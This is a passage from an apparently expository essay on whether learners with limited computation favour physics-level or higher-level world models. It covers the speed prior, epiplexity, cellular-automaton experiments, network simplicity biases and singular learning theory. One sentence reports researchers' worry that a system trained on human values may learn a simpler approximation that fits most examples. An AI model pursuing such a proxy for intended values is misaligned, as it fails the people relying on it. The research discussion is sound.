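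Wentworth is more hopeful about trained neural networks, some of which have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. A molecular simulation doesn't need such summaries because it carries more information from each moment to the next than any real system could.

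## How limits on computation change which description wins

In the argument for physics-level models, running time didn't matter, so a learner could predict the street camera's images by simulating every particle since the Big Bang. A real learner has to finish its calculation before the next image arrives.

One way to account for limited computation is to penalize running time by adding bits to each model's total for the steps it takes. This gives slow models less weight, but a slow model can still win if it is short enough. Another way is to set a *time bound*, which rules out every model that needs more than a certain number of steps, however short it is. The usual penalty barely affects the case for physics, while a realistic time bound rules out a molecular simulation of even a cup of water.

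### A price on running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed the standard price. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gives Levin's measure as

$$Kt(x) = \min_q \{\, l(q) + \log t(q, x) \,\}$$

where q is a program of l(q) bits that outputs x in t(q, x) steps. Doubling the running time costs one bit.

The sum of a program's length l, in bits, and the logarithm of its running time t measures the work of searching for it. There are 2^l programs of l bits, so running each for t steps takes 2^l × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is l + log t.

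With this price, enormous computations are cheap. Running for 10^100 steps adds only 332 bits, the length of about 42 characters of text.

In chess, for example, a short program can play perfectly by *minimax*, which means following every line of play to its end and assuming that each side always chooses its best move. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, whereas the neural networks that the program AlphaZero learned have tens of millions of parameters. Suppose minimax takes 8,000 bits of code and runs for 10^120 steps, Claude Shannon's rough count of the possible games. The penalty for running time adds 399 bits, for a total of about 8,400. A program that stores AlphaZero's network needs tens of millions of bits, even at one bit per parameter. Minimax therefore has a far lower total, although no computer could finish calculating its first move.

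The same thing happens in the street example, where the laws of physics, the address and the bridge rule came to about 360,000 bits and the invented human-scale model came to 10^7. Updating every Planck-sized cell in the observable universe once per Planck time since the Big Bang would take about 6 × 10^245 steps, which adds a little over 800 bits. The physics-level model would lose its lead only if it were slower than the human-scale model by a factor of about 2^(9.6 million).

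The logarithm stops being small if the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the system. An ordinary computer that stores the complete quantum state of N particles, each with two possible states, needs 2^N numbers. Updating them once takes at least 2^N steps, which adds N bits. For a cup of water, that would be more than 10^24 bits, and the human-scale model would easily win. A physics-level model could avoid this penalty by treating the molecules approximately, as small classical objects, or by using a quantum computer as the reference machine. So the time penalty stays small only if some adequate simulation avoids this exponential growth.

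### The speed prior

Kt depends on the best single program for a string. Like Solomonoff's mixture, Schmidhuber's *speed prior* gives weight to all programs, but it sets the weights using the same trade-off as Kt. It is based on FAST, a procedure that runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of length l(p) ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i − l(p)) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. A program of l bits that needs t steps therefore first finishes in phase l + log t.

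Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half the probability:

$$\text{Speed}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \,\to\, x \text{ in phase } i} 2^{-l(p)}$$

The inner sum covers the programs whose output begins with x in phase i. A program of length l and running time t that finishes in one phase also finishes in all later ones, so its contributions add up to a weight of about 2 × 2^(−2l)/t. Doubling its running time halves the weight. Adding one bit to its length divides the weight by four, because a longer program is less likely to be drawn and also gets fewer steps in each phase. A program one bit longer therefore has to run four times as fast to keep the same weight, so the speed prior penalises length more heavily relative to time than Kt does.

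Suppose one program produces the first n digits of an endless string in f(n) steps, and other programs for the same string need g(n) steps, where g grows faster than f. Schmidhuber proves that as n increases, the combined weight of the slow programs becomes negligible compared with that of the fast ones.

However, the long-run result can take a very large number of steps to appear. Suppose the human-scale model is 10^7 bits long and takes n steps, while the physics-level model is 360,000 bits long and takes n^4 steps to produce the same digits. Their weights become equal only when n reaches about 10^(1.9 million). If both models take a fixed number of steps per image, the theorem does not apply.

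The speed prior has a bigger effect on how a model can treat chance. Under Solomonoff's mixture, a physics-level model can leave 990 irrelevant bits of the starting state unspecified without losing weight, because the weights of the 2^990 programs that differ only in those bits add up. The speed prior penalizes length twice, dividing a program's weight by four for each extra bit instead of by two, so these programs together weigh only 2^(−990) times as much as one program without those bits. A physics-level model can avoid this penalty by filling in the details with a *pseudorandom generator*, a short program that expands a few random bits, called a *seed*, into a long output that looks random.

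Schmidhuber similarly argues that if our universe is a sample from the speed prior, apparently random events such as radioactive decay must follow a pattern that a short, fast program produces. Nobody has found such a pattern, but a learner can use the speed prior even if the universe was not sampled from it.

### One second of a cup of water

A time bound has a much larger effect, as a rough estimate for a cup of water shows. A cup holds about 250 grams of water, or 8 × 10^24 molecules, which rounds up to 10^25. Molecular simulations typically advance by about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time, because the bonds in a water molecule vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. Simulating one second therefore takes about 10^15 steps, or 10^40 updates of individual molecules.

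Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, citing the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If each update took only one operation, 10^26 operations would simulate the cup for ten femtoseconds, or about one vibration of a bond. A real update takes many, because each molecule's motion depends on its neighbours.

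Larger training runs would not help much. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips. A run of that size would extend the simulation to only 100 femtoseconds.

A trained network also has far less computation for each prediction than it had for training. It uses about two operations per parameter to process one *token*, a small unit of data such as a piece of a word. A network with 10^12 parameters therefore uses about two trillion operations per token, which is enough to update one in every five trillion molecules once.

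Suppose a camera films the cup for one second and two models predict the images equally well. The lengths in this table and the running time of the human-scale model are invented.

| Model | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus log of steps | Runs within 10^26 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every molecule | 10^6 | 10^40 | 1,000,133 | No |
| Human-scale | 10^7 | 10^15 | 10,000,050 | Yes |

With a logarithmic penalty on running time, the molecular model wins by nine million bits. A limit of 10^26 steps excludes it. A penalty proportional to running time would work much like a limit, because at one bit per billion steps, the molecular model's penalty would be 10^31 bits.

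Some physical descriptions still fit within the limit. Engineers can divide the cup into 250,000 cubes, each a millimetre wide, and calculate how water flows between them. A thousand time steps would then take 250 million updates. The equations are short and fast to run, but their basic quantities are pressures and velocities in small volumes rather than properties of particles. A time bound therefore favours descriptions at a higher level than molecules, though not necessarily the level at which people think.

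### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues build a time bound into the two-part code. Let X be data of n bits drawn from some source, and let T be the number of steps allowed for data of that length. They consider only programs that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability of any given data and generate a random sample. Among these, P* is the program with the shortest expected total:

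$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \{\, l(P) + \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)] \,\}$$

The two parts of that total have their own names:

$$S_T(X) = l(P^*), \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log P^*(X)]$$

*Epiplexity*, S_T(X), is the length of the best model that runs within the time limit T. *Time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with that model, and it measures how random the data look to an observer with this limit. The best model is the one that minimizes the sum of these two quantities. A longer time limit can never increase the sum, because every program that was available before is still available, but the model's share of the sum can rise or fall.

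Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output with the generator's short program and the seed. To an observer with a realistic time limit, the output looks like a million coin flips, with nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

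The generator runs quickly, but working out the seed from the digits takes too long, so a short, fast program can produce the data and still be useless for predicting them. A physics-level model of the street has a similar problem, because it would have to infer the state of the particles from the images before it could simulate what happens next.

Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound is weak, since the logarithm is only about 40 for data of 10^12 bits. The evidence that bounded observers need long models of natural data comes from experiments and estimates rather than from proofs.

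### The Game of Life as a prediction problem

Finzi and colleagues turn the Game of Life into a time-bounded problem in which an observer receives the starting grid and has to predict the grid k ticks later.

Suppose the grid has a million cells and k is 1,000. Applying the cell rule to every cell for k ticks takes a billion updates, so an observer limited to ten million can simulate only ten ticks. It could still predict that an undisturbed glider will be 250 cells further along its diagonal after k ticks. To predict more of the grid, the observer needs to recognise other kinds of object and know what happens when they collide, and each of these facts makes its model longer.

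The researchers use this difference to define *emergence*. Let Φ(X) be the grid one tick after X, and let Φ^k(X) be the grid after k ticks. Observer 1 has a time bound T₁ that grows more slowly with the size of the grid than observer 2's bound, T₂. The system is emergent if, as the grid gets larger,

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X) \mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi(X) \mid X) \ \text{ stays bounded}$$

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) \ \text{ grows without limit}$$

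The bar means that the model receives the starting grid as input. As an invented example, both observers might need 2,000 bits to predict one tick. To predict many ticks, the stronger observer adds an instruction to repeat the rule, which brings its total to 2,100 bits. The weaker observer might need 50,000 bits on a small grid and 500,000 on a large one, where more kinds of objects appear.

Finzi and colleagues have not proved that Life meets this definition. They expect a proof to be difficult, since small changes to the rule can destroy the behaviour. The definition also compares only model lengths, so a large gap does not show that the extra bits describe gliders.

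*Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) defines emergence by what an observer knows and measures information with Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. An observer who has Life's rules, the starting grid and k needs only a short program to produce the later grid, so by this kind of measure the later grid contains almost no new information. The time-bounded definition is more useful for predicting a learner's ontology, because a learner can know the rule for cells perfectly and still need gliders to make its predictions in time.

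### The rule 54 experiment

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler relative of Life, an *elementary cellular automaton*. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

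In a first experiment, they trained *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 ticks ahead under each of three rules. With rule 15, the networks soon predicted almost perfectly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the data looked random. With rule 54, they improved slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long, so a rule's length does not determine the length of a bounded observer's model.

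Rule 54 is easy to state: a cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1, and otherwise stays the same. It produces moving patterns similar to Life's gliders. In the main experiment, transformers had to predict the row after 64 ticks, by which time a cell's state can depend on the whole starting row. The researchers compared two kinds:

- The *non-looped* transformers predicted the final row directly.
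- The *looped* transformers predicted the row after every four ticks, using each prediction to make the next, and so reached the final row in 16 stages.

The looped transformers could stay close to the short solution of applying the rule repeatedly, since a cell's state four ticks later depends on only nine cells. But they had to produce 16 rows instead of one, and the researchers counted the extra rows towards both running time and description length. The researchers also tried two, four and eight stages, but none had an advantage over direct prediction.

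To estimate epiplexity, they needed the length of each trained network. Writing out every parameter can greatly overstate that length, so they encoded the training process instead. A *student* network learns from examples that a *teacher* network generates. Encoding each example takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions. The total is the length of a program that can rebuild the student, although a shorter program may exist.

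The researchers varied the sizes of the networks and found the shortest total description at each level of computation. At low levels, the non-looped transformers gave the shortest description. As computation increased, their totals fell and their epiplexity rose, meaning that longer models made better predictions. Above a certain threshold, the looped transformers gave the shorter description, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

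The experiment measured these lengths, and Finzi and colleagues infer from them what the networks had learned. They think the non-looped transformers recognised more and more kinds of moving pattern and learned how those patterns interact. The looped transformers probably learned to apply the rule step by step above the threshold, and probably lacked the computation to do so below it.

This explanation fits the results well, but the lengths alone can't confirm it, because a non-looped network could also get longer by learning shortcuts that have nothing to do with gliders. The definition of emergence also concerns what happens as the system grows without limit, so an experiment on one size of row can illustrate emergence but can't prove that rule 54 meets the definition.

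### Whether more computation leads back to physics

The threshold suggests that a time bound only delays the point at which a simplicity prior favors fundamental physics. A learner with little computation would use higher-level patterns, but would switch to the short underlying law once it had enough computation. If the real world works like rule 54, more powerful learners might eventually have less human-like world models.

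However, the experiment made the short law unusually easy to find, because the networks received the complete starting row and the looped ones also trained on the correct intermediate rows. By contrast, a street camera records neither particle positions nor the microscopic states between images.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the result of four ticks of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, but hid between zero and five of the starting cells. The networks eventually reached the best possible accuracy, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were checking every possible combination. Checking every combination is feasible for five hidden cells, which have only 32, but not for the particles in a street.

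Natural data also seem to behave differently from rule 54 at current levels of computation. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a network's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. For language, while computation T is scarce, epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19, so ten times as much computation makes the best model about one and a half times as long. The model gets longer because more computation reveals more structure, which takes more bits to record.

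These formulas assume smooth improvement, so they could not predict a sudden change like the one with rule 54. Finzi and colleagues accept that much simpler programs might model natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but they judge that no physically possible observer could do the computation such programs would need. They do not calculate how much computation that is, but the cup of water example supports their view. Current chips use very roughly 10^-12 joules per operation, so 10^40 operations would take 10^28 joules, about what the Sun emits in 26 seconds. Better chips would use less energy. But a computer is also made of atoms, and it is hard to see how it could track every atom in a street without being larger or slower than the street.

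The case for a return to physics is therefore strongest for small or simple systems. For the Sun and eight planets, a year of hourly steps requires only about 300,000 calculations of the gravity between pairs of bodies. Newton's law of gravity is both short and fast to compute for this system, so it can win even under a strict time bound. As computers get faster, direct simulation may become the best description of more systems, such as small groups of molecules, while a learner still describes the street around them in other terms.

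## Whether neural networks prefer short programs

The argument for physics-level models works only if the learner's measure of simplicity resembles program length on a plain machine. Ordinary training starts from random *parameters*, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes, and adjusts them in small steps only to reduce prediction error. Any preference for simple functions must therefore come from the architecture, the way training searches, or the data.

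### From parameters to functions

A network's parameters determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs. This correspondence is called the *parameter-function map*, and many parameter settings give the same function. For example, if a neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) is so negative that the neuron never fires, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

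Computer programs of a fixed length have the same kind of redundancy, as Bushnaq (2025) points out in *From SLT to AIT*. Suppose we pick a program of exactly 1,000 bits at random. If a computation needs only the first 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so at least 2^900 of the 2^1,000 programs carry it out, a share of at least 2^(−100). A computation that needs 200 bits may have a share of only 2^(−200). This gives a simplicity prior over computations, even though every program is equally likely.

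A network would have a similar prior if simple functions fixed few parameters and left the rest free. Whether they do depends on the map from parameters to functions. For example, someone could build a contrived network that computes one very complicated function for 99% of its parameter settings. The map therefore plays the same role as the reference machine in Solomonoff induction, and only experiments can show whether realistic networks favor simple functions.

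### Random networks and Boolean functions

Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, estimated it for functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a table of 128 binary digits describes each function completely, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. The researchers drew 10^8 random parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded the function that each setting gave. The probabilities fit a bound from earlier work:

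$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the complexity of f's table, and the constants a and b do not depend on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the limit on a function's probability by the same factor.

Each complex function is improbable, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−aK), their total probability changes as 2^((1−a)K). When a is 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. When a is 0.8, adding 100 bits of complexity multiplies the total probability by 2^20, or about a million.

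Earlier studies could not change the strength of this bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalise. Mingard and colleagues changed it by using tanh neurons, which have an S-shaped response, and varying the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. At 1, the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, by the researchers' estimate, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complicated ones.

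They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner that picks one of those functions at random.

| Learner | Functions before training | Typical function after training | Errors on simple targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, weight scale 1 | All complexities about equally likely | Simpler than the target | Fewest |
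| Network, weight scale 8 | Mostly complicated | More complicated than the target | Many more |
| Unbiased learner | Almost all complicated | Almost always complicated | No better than chance |

Both networks did poorly on very complicated targets, where a preference for simple functions is no help.

The researchers also predicted the complexity of the functions that training found. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has a 0.9^64, or roughly 0.1%, chance of fitting 64 random examples. For each level of complexity, they combined the chances of fitting the examples for the most accurate functions with the total probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity. The predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions found by *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error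 fastest.

Networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs showed a similar pattern. Larger initial weights made complicated functions more probable before training and increased errors on new images afterwards. These networks were too big for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is less direct.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that ordinary networks favour simple functions and that this helps them generalise. But Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training method introduces.

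### Simple outputs and short programs

Mingard and colleagues estimated the complexity of a function with a *Lempel–Ziv* measure, which belongs to the same family as the methods behind common file compressors. It scans the table of outputs from left to right for stretches that repeat earlier ones. The function that copies its first input has a table of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. A table without repeated stretches gets a high score, even if a short program produces it.

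Iterating a simple rule can produce such a table. Consider a function that takes 30 binary digits as the starting row of a cellular automaton, applies rule 30 for 1,000 ticks and returns the middle cell. A program for it might take 1,000 bits. Its table has 2^30 (about a billion) entries, and a Lempel–Ziv compressor probably couldn't shorten it much. Solomonoff's mixture would give this function a weight of at least about 2^(−1,000). If the bound for networks held with a = 1 and b = 0, and with complexity measured from the table, the function's probability would be at most about 2^(−1,000,000,000).

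The experiment with seven inputs could not reveal this difference because its tables had only 128 digits. A program can simply store such a table, so the shortest program is never much longer than 128 bits, and a program that iterates a rule may well need that many bits for its instructions. Table complexity and program length can differ greatly only when the table is much longer than the program.

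Replacing the Lempel–Ziv estimate with true Kolmogorov complexity would not settle the matter either. The bound is an upper limit on a function's probability, so it stops complicated functions from being probable but does not guarantee that every function with a short program is probable. The preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) says it would take much more work to tell whether the connection with Solomonoff induction is "superficial or profound".

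Physics-level models are the extreme case of a short program that runs for a long time and produces complicated outputs, so a bias towards simple tables gives no reason to expect a network to learn such a model.

Joar Skalse, who has worked on the same line of research, suggests a measure that would penalise slow simulations even more heavily. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he guesses that fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, favour functions with small *Boolean circuits*, and says this should be tested. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates, each of which acts once per input. A program can repeat a step 1,000 times with one short instruction, but a circuit generally needs about 1,000 copies of the gates for that step. Circuit size therefore grows roughly in proportion to running time,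 whereas Levin's penalty grows only with its logarithm.

### What gradient descent can find

A function's probability in random networks matters only if training finds probable functions. Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which gradient descent and random sampling of parameters gave roughly similar results. But because gradient descent moves in small steps, it may almost never reach some solutions that occupy plenty of parameter space.

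In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni, Dmitry Vaintrob gives the example of the *parity* problem. Someone secretly chooses a subset of 50 binary inputs, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1. Fifty bits are enough to specify the subset, and simple algebra can recover it from little more than 50 examples. Gradient descent has great difficulty finding it because predictions don't improve until every choice is right. A guess with 49 of the 50 choices right predicts the output correctly exactly half the time, the same as a guess with all of them wrong.

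Vaintrob concludes that a network learns a solution only if a path of successive improvements leads to it from a typical starting point. He thinks the learned solution is often more modular than the most compact one. A network that had already learned something like language and logic could solve parity another way, but it would not find the compact solution that a simplicity prior favours. Bushnaq, who proposed that deep learning roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, agrees that it matters a great deal which solutions gradient descent can find, and calls his own account simplified.

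A full physics-level model of a street seems hard to find for the same reason parity is. With the right laws of physics but the wrong address in the bridge rule, it would predict the camera's images no better than a model with the wrong laws, so training would not favor the right laws. A human-scale model can improve one piece at a time. A network that has learned only that cars tend to keep moving predicts better than one that has learned nothing. A network can also learn some physics this way, such as how fast things fall, but only at the scale of visible objects.

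### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq also proved a guarantee for networks that closely resembles the dominance bound for Solomonoff's mixture. It concerns an idealised learner that keeps every parameter setting within a certain range and weights each one by how well it has predicted so far. The learner receives N inputs in turn and predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each. Let w* be any setting in the range. Then for any tolerance ε,

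$$\text{learner's total error} \;\le\; C(w^*, \varepsilon) + N\varepsilon + \text{total error of } w^*$$

$$C(w^*, \varepsilon) = -\log \frac{\text{volume of the settings that match } w^*}{\text{volume of all the settings}}$$

All errors are expected values in bits. A setting matches w* if, for every input and label, the log probabilities given by the two differ by at most ε.

The proof follows Sterkenburg's proof for mixtures, using the fraction of the volume that matching settings occupy as the weight. The new term, Nε, appears because a matching setting may assign the whole list of labels a probability as low as 2^(−Nε) times the probability w* assigns.

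Suppose a network has ten million parameters, and matching a good predictor requires 1,000 of them to each lie in an interval covering 1/1,024 of its range, while the others can take any value. Each of the 1,000 contributes ten bits, so C is 10,000 bits. With a million labels and a tolerance of 0.001 bits per label, the learner loses at most 11,000 bits more than the good predictor, or 0.011 bits per label. Adding another ten million free parameters would not change the bound. This helps explain how a network with far more parameters than data can still predict well.

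The bound holds even when new inputs do not resemble old ones. Bushnaq's example is a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors that then has to label pictures taken indoors. This generality requires a strict definition of C, in which a matching setting has to agree with w* even on inputs that never occur. If some inputs are impossible, such as images above a certain brightness, excluding them gives a tighter bound.

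Like the dominance bound, this one constrains the network's predictions but not its internal workings. It also uses the volume of parameter settings instead of the program length used in Solomonoff's theory, so it would support the argument for physics only if the two measures roughly agreed.

### Whether networks are equivalent to programs

Bushnaq splits this question into two conjectures about how the network learner compares with a learner that weights programs by length but runs only those within fixed limits on time and memory.

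His first conjecture is that the program learner can predict about as well as the network learner, apart from an extra loss for describing the network's architecture. He thinks something like this is true because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network.

The second conjecture is the converse, that the network learner can predict about as well as any program within the limits, though its loss is higher by about the program's length plus a constant. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. Many architectures cannot simulate a general-purpose computer, even one with limited time and memory.

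Transformers can simulate such a computer if they are allowed to reason step by step, and so can *recurrent networks*, which feed their internal state back into themselves. Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be enough, but he could not complete the proof for transformers. He describes the obstacle in a comment on *From SLT to AIT*. His construction stores a program in the network's weights, with one neuron for each bit. A shorter program leaves some neurons unused, and a very negative bias can switch them off. But their weights are not completely free, because large enough values would switch the neurons back on. Each bit of the program therefore takes up more than one bit of parameter volume. If it takes up 1.5 bits, for example, the guarantee for a 360,000-bit program would allow an extra loss of 540,000 bits. A better construction might remove this factor, or the conjecture might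 need another property of the architecture.

Even a complete proof would cover only programs that finish within the time limit, so it would not support the claim that a network learns to simulate every particle in a street. It would also apply only to the idealised learner, not to gradient descent, which follows a single path through the parameters.

A more direct approach would be to change what training minimises. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that, for certain description-length objectives, the transformer that minimises the objective compresses any dataset as well as possible, up to a constant, as the limits on its resources increase. This shows that a transformer can in principle have something close to a preference for short programs. However, ordinary training does not use these objectives, and gradient descent might not find the model that minimises them.

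### What one forward pass can compute

A *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. In a standard transformer, it goes through the same number of layers however hard the problem is. If each layer carried out one step of a program, a program with 1,000 steps would need 1,000 layers.

Transformers can sometimes simulate a machine using fewer layers than the machine takes steps. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) describes a result about finite automata, whose only memory is their current state. Transformers can find the state of such a machine after T steps with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T.

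This is because each digit acts on the machine as a small table that lists the next state for every current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one that covers both steps. If each layer combines the tables in pairs, 1,024 steps take ten layers. But a table needs one entry for every state, and a row of 64 binary cells has about 2 × 10^19 states. This method is therefore impractical for simulating even a small cellular automaton, although a particular rule may have other shortcuts.

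Young and Witbrock suggest that a transformer may be more like a mixture of finite automata than a mixture of all programs. They cite experiments in which transformers generalised well on tasks that a finite automaton can solve and worse on tasks that need more elaborate memory. Proofs that networks can imitate any computer typically rely on storing unlimited memory in the digits of a neuron's value, but real networks have limited precision.

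Step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*, lets a transformer do more computation in sequence. The transformer writes intermediate results as tokens, reads them back and continues. A transformer with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can pass information through a million layers in all.

However, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so writing out an irregular Game of Life grid with a million cells would take about 60,000 tokens per tick. Chain of thought therefore suits calculations whose intermediate results are short. The positions and speeds of the cars on a street fit into a few tokens, but the positions of the street's particles do not.

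### Networks trained on a universal machine

Training data can also give a network a preference for short programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the outputs of random programs. When such programs run on a universal machine, their outputs follow the probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture, so a network that learned to predict them as well as possible would make the same predictions as the mixture. They prove that their training method approaches this ideal as the limits on program length, running time, output length and amount of data all increase, provided the network can represent the ideal predictor and training can find it.

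They used a programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and produced up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences.

Larger networks generally predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. The researchers could not compute the ideal predictor's loss, so they compared the networks' losses with an upper limit on it. To get it, they removed needless instructions from the program behind each sequence and calculated the probability of drawing the shortened program. All the networks did better than the limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the limit is loose because it counts only one of the many programs that produce each sequence, so doing better than it is only a modest achievement.

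A simpler test used data for which the best possible predictor is known, which allowed an exact comparison. The data came from random sources in which the probability of the next digit depended on a varying number of earlier digits. The best predictor averages over all the sources that might have produced the data. The largest transformers matched its performance, as did the largest *LSTMs*, a kind of recurrent network. So networks can learn to predict as well as a mixture of many hypotheses, at least when the hypotheses are simple.

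The transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while the LSTMs did much better. Young and Witbrock, who discussed the experiment later the same year, think the cause may be how these transformers encoded each symbol's position, since training included no positions beyond 256. If that is right, another encoding might fix the problem, and the failure is weak evidence about whether transformers can learn general programs.

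The experiment shows that networks can acquire some of the ideal learner's behaviour from suitable data. The researchers built a preference for short programs into the data by making such programs common, so the result does not show that a network trained on street images would have the same preference. Every program also stopped within 1,000 steps, so the data contained no short programs with very long running times.

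### The dispute over singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* offers another account of simplicity in networks. Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which measures how precisely the parameters near a solution have to be set. Halving the tolerated error shrinks the volume of acceptable settings by a factor of about 2^λ. In an ordinary model with D parameters and no redundancy, λ is D/2, and redundant parameters make it smaller.

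Supporters of singular learning theory, such as Jesse Hoogland in the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, claim that it explains why networks generalise. With enough data, the solutions with a low λ come to dominate others that fit equally well, and the low-λ solutions seem to be the simple ones.

Skalse objects that a low λ need not mean a simple function. He gives the example of a learner that fits polynomials and has more redundant parameters for the higher powers, which he says can favour a complicated polynomial over the simplest one that fits. He argues that the theory leaves out the parameter-function map, which determines whether the favoured functions are simple. His own explanation is that the maps of real networks strongly favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling among the parameter settings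 that fit the data.

Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, was unsure about the polynomial example but agreed that one could construct such a case. He replied that λ measures how complex a function is to represent with a particular model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the complexity of the function in itself. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, is defined relative to a universal machine. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, added that Skalse's alternative could count as part of singular learning theory, because it too studies models with redundant parameters.

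Skalse is right that the theorems alone do not explain why networks generalise from small amounts of data, since they also hold for learners that generalise badly. But his account relies on experiments that measured the complexity of output tables, so it does not establish a preference for short programs either. Both sides need facts about how particular architectures map parameters to functions.

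### When a simpler, less accurate model wins

Singular learning theory does give a useful formula for choosing between two solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a region U of parameter settings around a simple solution and a region V around a more accurate but more complicated one. Let ℓ be a solution's average loss per example. After n examples, a Bayesian learner's odds are approximately

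$$\log \frac{p(U)}{p(V)} \approx n(\ell_V - \ell_U) + (\lambda_V - \lambda_U)\log n$$

with natural logarithms. The advantage in accuracy grows in proportion to n and the advantage in simplicity only as log n, so the accurate solution wins eventually. Suppose U loses 0.01 more per example and its λ is lower by 50. The learner then favours U until it has seen about 54,500 examples. By 100,000 examples, the odds are about 10^184 to one in favour of V.

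Gradient descent can behave in a similar way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Liam Carroll and others, who trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the input. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, and later settled on one that had memorised the training problems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a system trained to follow human values may similarly learn a simpler approximation that gets most of the examples right, even if the data specify those values exactly.

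When two solutions predict equally well, the first term of the formula is zero, and the odds are n raised to the power of the difference in λ. After a million examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one. Two ways of computing the same function can differ in λ because λ is a property of a region of parameter settings, whereas the parameter-function map does not distinguish them. A difference in λ could therefore make a model of cells more probable than a model of gliders, or the reverse, even if their predictions were identical.

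Which of them has the lower λ probably depends on the architecture. If a network's layers have separate parameters, simulating 16 ticks of Life at one tick per layer requires setting the parameters for the cell rule 16 times. A looped network reuses the same layers for each tick, so those parameters have to be set only once.

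## What networks trained on physical systems learn

Planetary orbits are a useful test of what a network learns because they have two short descriptions. Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton described the force that bends the path, and the same force explains tides and falling objects. A network could predict a planet's next position using either description, so its accuracy alone does not show which one it uses.

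### A transformer trained on orbits

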